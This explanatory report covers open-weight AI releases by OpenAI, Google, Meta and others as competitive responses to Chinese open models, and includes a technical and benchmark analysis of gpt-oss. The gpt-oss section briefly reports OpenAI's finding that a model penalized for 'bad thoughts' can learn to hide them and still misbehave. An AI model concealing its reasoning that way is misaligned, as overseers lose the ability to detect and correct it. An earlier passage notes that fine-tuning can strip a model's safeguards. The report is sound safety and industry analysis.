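# Open-weight releases by leading AI companies in answer to open-model rivals

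## Open weights and the rivals who released them first

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The strongest models of 2026 are closed, meaning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the underlying files private and sell access through apps and a paid programming interface. Several companies whose best models trail those three have given their models away, and most of the leading companies in this group are Chinese. OpenAI and Google also publish open models, gpt-oss and Gemma, that are weaker than the ones they sell. Rivals further back were already giving models away when gpt-oss and Gemma appeared. That order matters because a company that depends on a paid product has good reasons not to give away something similar.

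### What a download contains

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, split into pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly to improve the output. After training, the weights are a set of files, and anyone who has those files and the code to run them has the model.

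*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires an open-weight model to come with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that splits up the text), a full account of its architecture and enough code to compute the whole probability distribution for any input. A closed model takes in and returns text through an interface, and the user doesn't see what happens in between, which may involve several models and extra processing before and after.

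A person who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without an account and without the developer seeing the questions. How hard this is depends on the model's size. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 816 of the combined 1,024 gigabytes, so the fit is tight, and the computers are expensive. The largest open models are more than three times that size and need servers. People without servers can pay a hosting company such as Together AI or Fireworks AI to run an open model for them. Open models are free in the sense that nobody has to pay the developer for each use, but someone still has to pay for the chips and electricity.

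Users can also modify the weights and pass them on. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's records or text in a language the original developer neglected. It produces new weights that the user can keep or, if the licence permits, publish. Some of these derivatives improve the model for a particular purpose, while others remove its refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warn that a single maliciously tuned version can reach many users once someone uploads it. They add that fine-tuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

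A company can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but it cannot withdraw them afterward, because deleting the official download page does not delete the copies other people have downloaded. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open release. Open release also makes flaws harder to fix. When the owner of a closed model finds a flaw, it fixes the model on its own servers and every user gets the fix. The developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

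### Open weights, open source and the licences

People in the industry often call these models "open source", but most of them are not. Open-source software comes with its source code, from which a programmer can rebuild the program and check how it works. The equivalent for a model would include the training data and the training code, and most developers publish neither. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) says that open weights "provide only the finished artifact", whereas source code once meant the complete blueprint. An outsider can test such a model freely and still be unable to reproduce it or find out what it learned from. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that developers may have legitimate reasons for withholding components, such as privacy and competition, and asks only that they state precisely which ones they share.

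Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, alter and sell a model, subject to small duties like keeping the copyright notice. They cannot bar a particular use, because the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that discriminate between fields of activity. A developer who wants to forbid military use, for instance, has to write a different kind of licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4% of the top 500 models, with Apache 2.0 on 223 and MIT on 63.

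Other developers write their own terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Meta's Llama models as an example of models that are open-weight but not open source, because their licence is restrictive and Meta publishes the code for running them but not the code for training them. Meta released Muse Spark Open under a Muse Model License with "limited commercial terms". It is free for many developers, which implies that it is not free for all. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, also released Kimi K3 under its own licence, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*.

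The restrictions in custom licences probably do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* judges their enforceability to be often limited. Their legal basis is also uncertain, because open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* considers it unlikely that model weights qualify for copyright, though no court has settled the question. A large cloud company with a legal department will presumably respect commercial terms anyway, so custom licences are more useful for collecting money from big users than for stopping misuse by anonymous ones.

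### Two techniques behind the current models

Nearly all the large open models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their parameters sit in separate blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few blocks to use for each token. *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists both the total parameters and the number active for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, a little under 4%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 552 billion and uses 16 billion. All the parameters must fit in memory, but only the active ones are used in the computation, so a model can be hard to fit on hardware and still fairly cheap to run. This helps hosting companies, and through them anyone who wants to undercut a closed model on price.

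Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, which takes far less computing than teaching it the same skills from scratch. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta distilled its Muse Glimmer models, which are small enough for a laptop, from the then-closed Muse Spark. A company with a strong private model can thus make a weaker public one without releasing the original.

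The technique also works between companies, since anyone with an account can collect a closed model's answers. According to the software vendor Miraflow, Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold millions of conversations with its model Claude and training on the results, and made similar accusations against DeepSeek and MiniMax. If the accusations are right, open models came close to closed ones partly by training on their answers, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. In the launch post for K3.1 Pro, Kimi attributes the improvement over K3 to using much more computing for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic score rewards successful attempts.

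### The spoiler strategy

A firm follows a spoiler strategy when it gives away a good model so that the leaders cannot charge much for theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader earns $10 billion a year from selling access to its model, and a lagging firm earns $100 million from one that is nearly as good. If the lagging firm publishes its weights, it loses at most that $100 million. If the free model is good enough for a tenth of what the leader's customers do, they might move that work to it, or the leader might cut its prices by a tenth to keep them. Either way, the leader loses $1 billion, ten times the most the spoiler could lose, even if the spoiler wins no paying customers.

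The example assumes that the free model is "good enough" for some uses. If customers need the best model for everything, a free second-best one takes nothing from the leader. How often they need the best is a question about the economics of free rivals, but the example does explain which companies give models away. Fortune (2025) reported that most leading labs see a commercial case against openness, because an open release lets rivals copy the technology, adapt it or turn it into a commodity. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had pointed out in 2024 that this reasoning did not apply to Meta, which does not depend on selling access to models. He said that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers.

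Moonshot is a less clear case because it does sell access. It unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, suggests that this shortage made publishing the weights a practical choice, since other companies could run K3 on their own chips and serve users whom Moonshot could not. Moonshot lost nothing by giving up sales it could not fulfil. It also gave itself a short head start by selling K3 for ten days before releasing the weights.

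That motive for openness involves no spoiling, and there are others. A young company wants developers to know its name, and a government may like to see its country's models used abroad. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, presents the releases as a challenge to a Western "oligopoly" and as a service to poorer countries. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive mattered most, but the effect on the leading companies is much the same whichever it was. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described Moonshot and its peers as threatening to turn the best American models into "expensive niche products". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned the same month that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism".

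### From Llama to Kimi

Meta was the first of these companies to make open weights its main strategy. It launched the Llama family in February 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of it, and followed with Llama 2 that July. Meta said openness would make the models safer because developers would stress-test them and find problems that Meta could then fix. Fortune (2023) reported this alongside the opposing view of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called OpenAI's own earlier openness "wrong" and expected that within a few years everyone would find open-sourcing AI obviously unwise. Meta made little money from access to Llama. According to Nolan, Llama gave Meta influence over what other developers built, while rivals took more of the revenue.

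The lead among open models then moved to China. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Closed models had used that method first, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 only 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score. Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, built up its Qwen family of models over the same period. By March 2026, Xinhua reported, Alibaba's models had more user-made variants than Google's and Meta's combined. Alibaba's largest open model, Qwen3.8, has 2.4 trillion parameters.

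Moonshot, founded in March 2023, came later and rose fastest. It released Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, in July 2025 and K2 Thinking in November. The newsletter Understanding AI called K2 Thinking arguably the best open model in the world, noting that Artificial Analysis ranked it above every model not made by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Moonshot released two more versions by April 2026, followed by K3. At its release, K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's general ranking, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot sold access to it at a third of Fable 5's price.

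According to NBC Palm Springs, Meta turned its attention late in 2025 to a closed model, Muse Spark, to compete directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. It returned to open weights in August 2026 with the Glimmer models and a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg argued for American open-source AI as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot. In October it opened Muse Spark too. Nolan reads the return partly as an effort to regain momentum after Meta's recent models had fallen short of the leaders'. On that reading, Meta followed the pattern in the invented example, closing its best model when it hoped to sell a leading model and opening it after it had fallen behind.

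As of December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode. Raschka gives it 337 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. It leads other open models by a wide margin on some tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder set of evaluations in late October, K3.1 Pro scored 46, while the best open models already available to download scored 32.

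Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.AI came behind it in Artificial Analysis's list of large open models as it stood before December, and the top dozen entries were all Chinese. The lead among American open models has changed hands quickly. Meta introduced Muse Spark Open on October 15 as the most capable open-weight model from the United States. By December 1, Amazon (2026) had released Ergo, which placed first among American open models on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon reported. Ergo also has the highest American score on the Progress Index, 323, according to Raschka's figures. The open models from OpenAI and Google score lower.

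## What makes an open release defensive

Calling an open release defensive is a claim about why the company made it. Rivals released open models before gpt-oss and Gemma, but that does not prove that OpenAI and Google were responding to them. Companies release models for many reasons, and when open models come out every few weeks, any new one will come soon after a rival's.

A counter-release is an open-weight release that meets four conditions:

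- The company sells a stronger closed model, and that model is among the best available.
- Rivals' open models already serve the people who would use the released model, or soon would.
- The company keeps the released model weaker than the one it sells.
- Without the rivals' open models, the company would have released nothing, or released its model later, or released a weaker one.

An open release is defensive only if the company also sells a top model, because a company without one has little to defend. A lagging company that gives away one model and charges for a slightly better one is still mostly attacking the leaders.

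The condition about users excludes releases that compete with nobody. For example, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, given away to biologists, takes no users from DeepSeek. The condition includes the words "or soon would" because a company may publish a model to pre-empt a rival's release, as OpenAI once planned to. Those words also make the condition easy to meet, since somebody is always about to release another open language model. The condition is therefore meaningful only when applied to a particular group of users, such as programmers who want a model on their own laptops.

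In a defensive release, the free model is weaker than the company's best one, because publishing the best model would give up the income the company is trying to protect. This condition is the easiest to check, since anyone can run the same tests on both models. A company can meet it by training a smaller model or by publishing an old one after replacing it. Deciding how much weaker the free model should be is harder, because it has to be good enough to attract users without taking sales from the paid product.

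The last condition is a counterfactual. It compares the actual release with what the company would have done if the rivals' open models had not existed, which nobody can observe. This is a separate question from what the executives wanted. Suppose a company decides in January to publish a model in August to help with hiring. In March a rival publishes a good open model, and the executives start hoping to take its users. They now have a competitive motive, but the model would have come out in August anyway, so it is not a counter-release. Now suppose the executives care only about being popular with developers, who are drifting away because a rival gives them free weights. The company's release meets the condition even though nobody there talks about hurting the rival, because there would be no release without the rival.

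Rivals can also influence only part of a release. If a company had planned to release a small open model in December but published a larger one in August after a rival's release, the rival accounts for the four-month advance and the extra capability, but not for the company's earlier decision to release an open model.

### OpenAI's messages about Stability

The most candid evidence about OpenAI comes from thousands of pages of internal messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. Musk, who funded OpenAI in its early years, accuses its leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

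On October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board about open source. He proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and doing so "before Stability or someone else does" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Stability AI had published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, that August. Altman told the board that the release would help discourage others from releasing similarly capable models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

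This plan meets every part of the definition. GPT-3 was two years old and OpenAI was already selling improved versions of it, so the free model would have been weaker than the paid ones. The users were people Stability might soon reach, and Altman wanted to move quickly because of Stability.

Text messages from the same year show OpenAI's leaders did not all see it this way. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Ilya Sutskever worrying that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, replied that OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards among a fast-growing group of developers. She thought reaching more people would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to pushing a model out within a couple of weeks, "at any cost", in response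 to hearing that Stability was about to open a similar one.

Murati's message is better evidence than Sutskever's of what OpenAI would have done without competition, because it concerns timing. OpenAI was apparently considering hurrying a release because of what a rival might do.

These messages are limited evidence because lawyers chose the exhibits and reporters quoted the liveliest of them. More importantly, OpenAI did not publish the model. The next language model it opened was gpt-oss, which Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) dates to August 5, 2025, almost three years after Altman's email. The motive in that email did not lead to a release in 2022, so it may not explain the one in 2025. Altman had hoped to stop start-ups from raising money, but by 2025 it was far too late to do that to Alibaba, which can pay for Qwen out of its other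 businesses. OpenAI could still compete with rivals for users, but it could no longer keep them out of the market.

### Altman on "the wrong side of history"

Altman made his best-known remark about open models in a Reddit question-and-answer session on January 31, 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. Asked about releasing model weights, he replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here". Retellings often omit what he said next, that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025).

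News coverage tied the remark to DeepSeek, though Altman's answer does not mention it. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, has "DeepSeek shock" in its headline. The connection is plausible, since *CEO Sam Altman admits to OpenAI being on ‘wrong side of history’* (D'Cruze, 2025) reports that he acknowledged elsewhere in the session that competitors such as DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead.

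In the 2022 email, more than two years before DeepSeek released R1, Altman told the board that OpenAI had been having "extensive discussions" about open source. OpenAI was therefore already considering the idea, but DeepSeek may have made it urgent. An open model was a low priority for OpenAI in January 2025, and six months later the company published two.

Altman was more direct after the release. CNBC reported in August 2025 that he had told journalists the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models if OpenAI had not acted. He called this a large factor in the decision, though not the only one. That comes close to saying that the release depended on the Chinese models, but it was also a convenient claim a few weeks after the US government had called for more American open models, so it deserves somewhat less weight. Even so, the email, the timing and this statement all support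 the same conclusion. Gpt-oss probably meets the condition at least in its weaker form, meaning that without the Chinese models OpenAI would have published something later or less capable. It is much harder to say whether OpenAI would have published nothing.

### The memo about having no moat

There is less evidence about Google, and the most famous piece is easy to overrate. In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated a document inside the company titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI". A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's usage, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Sernau argued that Google was losing its edge less to OpenAI than to open models such as Meta's first Llama, which had recently leaked to the public. He thought people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and he suggested that Google publish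 the weights of some of its own small models. The document leaked in May, and Fortune (2023) then named Sernau as its author.

Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, ten months after Sernau circulated the memo, but the memo is poor evidence that Google took his advice. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published the leaked text for the research firm SemiAnalysis with a warning that it was one employee's opinion. They disagreed with it, as did the other researchers they asked. A couple of months later, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. Sernau had thought of a defensive release well before Gemma, but it is unknown whether anyone at Google with the power to order one agreed with him.

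Google's history also counts against a purely defensive reading. It published the weights of two language models, BERT in 2018 and T5 in 2019, when no rival's free model threatened anything it sold. Given that record, Google might well have published a small model related to Gemini regardless of what Meta did.

Licence changes are better evidence that a release is defensive. Google released the early Gemma models under its own terms, which restricted some uses, and moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence with Gemma 4 in April 2026. By then DeepSeek and Alibaba had been offering models under permissive licences for some time. A company gives up some control when it loosens a licence, and gains little if users have no alternative, so this change looks like a response to competition. Competition would explain the terms of Gemma 4, but not why Google started Gemma.

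### Motives that need no rival

Hiring is the oldest of the other motives. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote in an email that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI later released the email to defend itself against Musk, and TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from it that the company's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. Sutskever was writing about research in general, not about weights, but the same reasoning applies to weights because many researchers like to work where outsiders can see what they make.

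An open model is also useful for comparing chips. In August 2026 OpenAI published speed tests of Jalapeño, a chip it had designed for running AI models, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. The tests included gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models. Other chip companies can run that model on their own hardware and compare the results, which they could not do with a closed GPT model. But OpenAI published the tests a year after releasing the model, so they can hardly have been the reason for the release.

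A hospital or a defence ministry may refuse to send its data to an outside company and so need a model it can run on its own premises. OpenAI loses few sales by giving such a customer free weights, and the customer may buy something else from it later. Google has further reasons to release weights, because it rents out servers on which people can run Gemma and sells phones that can hold a small model.

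These motives depend on rivals more than they appear to. OpenAI has more reason to offer a hospital a free model quickly if the hospital can already download Qwen. Before good open models existed, the hospital had to accept a closed model or wait. Developer goodwill is also worth more when other companies are competing for it, and Murati mentioned setting standards and reducing competition in the same message. Without rivals' open models, the case for openness as a recruiting tool would stay about the same, but the case for serving on-premises customers would probably weaken.

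Hiring, research and goodwill were already good reasons to publish weights in 2021, yet OpenAI released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025. This suggests that those motives were not enough by themselves. The arrival of strong Chinese open models is the obvious explanation for the change. Another possible explanation is that by 2025 OpenAI had a large subscription business in ChatGPT, which a downloadable model threatens less than it threatens sales to programmers. Google had been publishing models all along, so the case that rivals made the difference is weaker for Gemma than for gpt-oss.

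### Nvidia, xAI and Meta

Nvidia's Nemotron family of open language models is not a counter-release, because Nvidia makes its money from chips and has no leading closed model to protect. Free models give people a reason to buy more of Nvidia's chips, and even a popular open model from China is good for Nvidia as long as people run it on those chips. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* lists Nvidia among the companies that support open models and want more options centred on the United States. A Chinese model that ran best on Chinese chips could still threaten Nvidia. Releasing a Nemotron model in answer would be defensive in the ordinary sense, but it would protect Nvidia's chip sales rather than the price of a closed model.

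Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, opens old models after replacing them. It published Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. TechBriefly (2026) reported that he confirmed the plan in February 2026. At the Musk-Altman trial that year, a lawyer asked whether xAI had open-sourced its advanced versions of Grok, and Musk answered "No, but it will", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. By August the company was selling Grok 4.6, its flagship according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

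The free Groks are certainly weaker than the paid ones, but it is much less clear that xAI meant them to win anyone over. Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters and probably needed 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, by the estimate of Willison (2024) in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, so few people could run it. Grok 2.5 came out less than three weeks after gpt-oss, and Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, presented it as part of a contest with Chinese developers. Its licence suggests otherwise, because a company trying to win developers back from Qwen would be unlikely to offer them an older model on stricter terms. xAI had released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported that the newer model's licence allowed free use only for research and non-commercial projects, required commercial users to follow xAI's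 guidelines and forbade anyone to train other large models with it.

Musk may also have published weights to look consistent in his criticism of OpenAI. He first sued the company in February 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding ideals, and xAI released Grok-1's weights the next month. This is a guess about motive, but it fits the dates at least as well as a response to Chinese rivals does, since DeepSeek's R1 came out ten months after Grok-1.

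Meta is the hardest case to classify. Llama was not a counter-release, because Meta sold no stronger model for it to protect. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, available in its own apps and to a few selected partners. Fortune (2026) called this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta began selling access in July at low prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Zuckerberg's complaint that other labs' pricing "has very high margins" and notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. Even with a closed model, Meta was acting as a spoiler, going after the leaders' profits with low prices instead of free downloads.

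Meta's August 10 release of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, meets most of the definition. Meta was selling a stronger model, Muse Spark, and Chinese developers already offered free models to similar users. Zuckerberg also named the competition as a reason. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him opposing restrictions on foreign open models and writing that American ones should "be the best globally".

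Other motives could also explain Meta's release. *Meta Reopens Its Models*, an analyst's note (Patience, 2026), calls it a distribution strategy for hardware that Meta does not control, such as other companies' PCs. Zuckerberg's essay came with a list of requests to Washington, so his case for American open models was partly lobbying. The timing doesn't tie the release to one rival either. Meta said in April that it hoped to open future versions of Muse Spark. That was three months before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, but after DeepSeek and earlier Kimi models had come out.

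Meta also promised on August 10 to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, five days after launching it as a closed model. That promise fits the definition less well than Glimmer does, because Nolan described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market, and a company protecting a paid product does not usually offer to give away the best version of it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* has since documented a newer version, so the model Meta promised to release may be only one update behind the one it sells.

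Glimmer fails the definition only because Meta trailed the leading AI companies. Muse Spark did worse than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding, reasoning and writing, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model*. If Muse Spark had matched them, Glimmer would have counted as a counter-release with the same weights. Meta's position matters because the leaders had large paid businesses to protect, while Meta had started selling access to its model only the month before.

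## gpt-oss and what OpenAI kept closed

OpenAI had a business of that kind to protect when it released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. Both take in and produce only text. They were very good at mathematics and programming for their size but knew fewer facts than the models OpenAI was selling. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and kept its weights private.

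### Fitting the larger model on one chip

Both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 116.8 billion parameters and 36 layers, with 128 experts in each layer. The router picks four experts for each token, so about 5.1 billion parameters are active. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters and 24 layers, with 32 experts in each. It also uses four experts per token, with 3.6 billion parameters active.

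The larger gpt-oss model is almost six times the size of the smaller one but does only about 1.4 times as much computing per token. Speed tests in *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) are consistent with this. On the same type of hardware, the smaller model produced 178 tokens per second and the larger one 128, also a ratio of 1.4. The match may be partly luck, since the paper lists eight active experts for the larger model and OpenAI lists four.

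Memory is the bigger obstacle. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that precision, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes and need at least three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. OpenAI instead stored the experts' weights in a format called MXFP4. Each weight gets 4 bits, which allows at most sixteen values, and every block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor. The scaling factor adds a quarter of a bit per weight, for a total of 4.25 bits.

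The experts hold 114.71 billion of the larger model's parameters. If the rest stayed at 16 bits, the sum is:

- Experts: 114.71 billion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 60.9 billion bytes
- Everything else: 2.12 billion × 2 bytes = 4.2 billion bytes
- Total: about 65.2 billion bytes

That is 60.7 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte), and OpenAI lists the file at 60.8 gibibytes. The model fits on one 80-gigabyte chip and leaves about 15 gigabytes free.

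Some of that space goes to a running record of the text so far, which the model uses to generate each new token. Given the dimensions in the model card and two bytes per number, the record takes 2,048 bytes per token in each layer. Half of the layers cover only the last 128 tokens, so their share is tiny. The other 18 cover the whole text, so the record for a text of the maximum length, 131,072 tokens, takes up about 4.8 gigabytes. One chip can therefore hold the model and the records for perhaps two or three such texts at once.

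The same arithmetic gives 13.8 gigabytes for gpt-oss-20b, which is why OpenAI could advertise it for machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. Rounding weights this coarsely can make a model worse. OpenAI did the later stages of training with the experts already in the 4-bit format, so its published scores should reflect any accuracy lost to rounding.

### Reasoning effort and tools

A user can set either model's reasoning to low, medium or high by writing a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the problems on low, 80.0% on medium and 92.5% on high, without tools. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, moving from low to high raised its score only from 85.9% to 90.0%. Longer reasoning helps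 much more when the model can work out the answer than when it has to know it already.

The extra reasoning takes time. gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. At 30 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a laptop, one answer would take about 11 minutes.

OpenAI also trained the models to use a web browser, run Python code and call functions that a developer defines. In one demonstration in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), a user asked gpt-oss-120b how many experts it had per layer. The model called the browser more than 27 times before it found an article describing a leak of its own specifications. OpenAI published basic code for the tools, but whoever runs the model has to connect them to services such as a search engine, which does not come with the weights.

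### What came with the weights and what did not

Besides the weights, OpenAI published the tokenizer, code for running the models and software for its "harmony" chat format, which marks who wrote each message and whether users should see it. The models work properly only with this format. OpenAI released them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with a usage policy.

Users also get the models' full reasoning, while OpenAI's closed reasoning models gave them only summaries. OpenAI had avoided training the reasoning directly because it had found that a model penalized for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and still misbehave. This left the reasoning fairly raw. When told never to mention the number five, for example, gpt-oss-120b complied in its answers but wrote "five" repeatedly in its reasoning. OpenAI advised developers not to show customers the unfiltered reasoning.

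Its account of the training is much less detailed. OpenAI trained the models on trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with an emphasis on science, mathematics and code, and their knowledge ends in June 2024. It used filters built for GPT-4o to remove some hazardous material, especially on biology. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to about six weeks on a cluster of 2,000. OpenAI then fine-tuned the models on examples and used a large amount of reinforcement learning, in a process similar to the one for o4-mini, a small reasoning model it was selling at the time.

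At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the training run would have cost about $4 million, which many companies could afford. But they could not repeat it from this description, because OpenAI published neither the data nor the training code. The choice of problems for reinforcement learning and how the answers are scored probably matter a great deal, and OpenAI described the problems only as covering "coding, math, science, and more".

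That is typical of open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

OpenAI also released no base model, which is a model that has only learned to continue text. Developers train a base model further to answer questions, reason and refuse harmful requests. Without one, researchers have nothing to compare the finished models with to see what this training changed, and a company that wants to train in its own style must first counteract OpenAI's. OpenAI withheld the deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b too, which it had made to study worst-case misuse.

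The gpt-oss files gave rivals little help with the design of OpenAI's closed models. Fortune (2025) reported that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, wrote before the release that OpenAI had used only publicly known components. OpenAI also reserved some features for paying customers, telling developers that its paid interface remained the best option if they wanted a model with built-in tools or one that handles more than text.

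### How close gpt-oss came in 2025

OpenAI was not entirely consistent about how gpt-oss compared with its own closed models. In the launch post, it said that gpt-oss-120b "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on competition programming, general problem solving and tool use, and beats it on health questions and competition mathematics. In the model card, published the same day, it said only that the model "approaches" o4-mini on most of the same tests.

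The first independent results supported the model card. Artificial Analysis (quoted in Willison, 2025) found the larger model ahead of o3-mini but behind o4-mini and o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model.

OpenAI had released o3-mini in January 2025 and o4-mini in April, so gpt-oss-120b was roughly four to six months behind OpenAI's own products. That lag was fairly ordinary. By Raschka's measure, several well-known open models were two to six months behind the best closed ones at release, though the comparison is rough because he uses a single index and counts closed models from every company. The similarity is still a little surprising, because Meta and DeepSeek were publishing their best models and OpenAI was not. Part of the explanation is that gpt-oss was small. Also, in the week gpt-oss was released, OpenAI was comparing it with models that GPT-5 was about to replace.

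OpenAI did not compare the general abilities of gpt-oss with those of rivals' models. At a press briefing it said that others could test further and "make up their own minds", according to Fortune. Artificial Analysis tested the models within a day and called gpt-oss-120b the most capable American open-weight model, but put it behind two Chinese ones. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 59 on its index and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 64. Both are considerably larger, which Artificial Analysis thought was notable, and Qwen3 has about twice as many parameters in total. Artificial Analysis rated gpt-oss-120b the best model that could run on a single H100 and gpt-oss-20b the best that could run on a consumer graphics card.

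Small models are also cheap to serve. On launch day, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that hosting companies charged a median of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI was charging $1.10 and $4.40 for o4-mini, and $2 and $8 for o3. A customer who could make do with gpt-oss-120b paid between a sixth and a seventh of the price of o4-mini, or about a twelfth of the price of o3. OpenAI did not offer gpt-oss through its own paid interface at launch, and none of that money had to go to it.

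gpt-oss looks like a serious threat to sales of o4-mini. The size of the threat depends on how many o4-mini customers needed only what gpt-oss did well.

### Good at sums, bad at facts

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has almost six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, but the two models scored about the same on two benchmarks. With tools, gpt-oss-20b solved 98.7% of the 2025 AIME problems and gpt-oss-120b solved 97.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, the larger model scored 62.4% and the smaller one 60.7%.

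They made a big difference to factual recall. OpenAI tested this with SimpleQA, which consists of about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks about people. The models could not use a browser. The following results, in percent, come from those tests and from others on which gpt-oss did worse than o4-mini:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, right answers | 16.8 | 6.7 | 23.4 |
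| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 78.2 | 91.4 | 75.0 |
| PersonQA, right answers | 29.8 | 15.5 | 35.6 |
| PersonQA, wrong answers | 49.1 | 53.2 | 36.1 |
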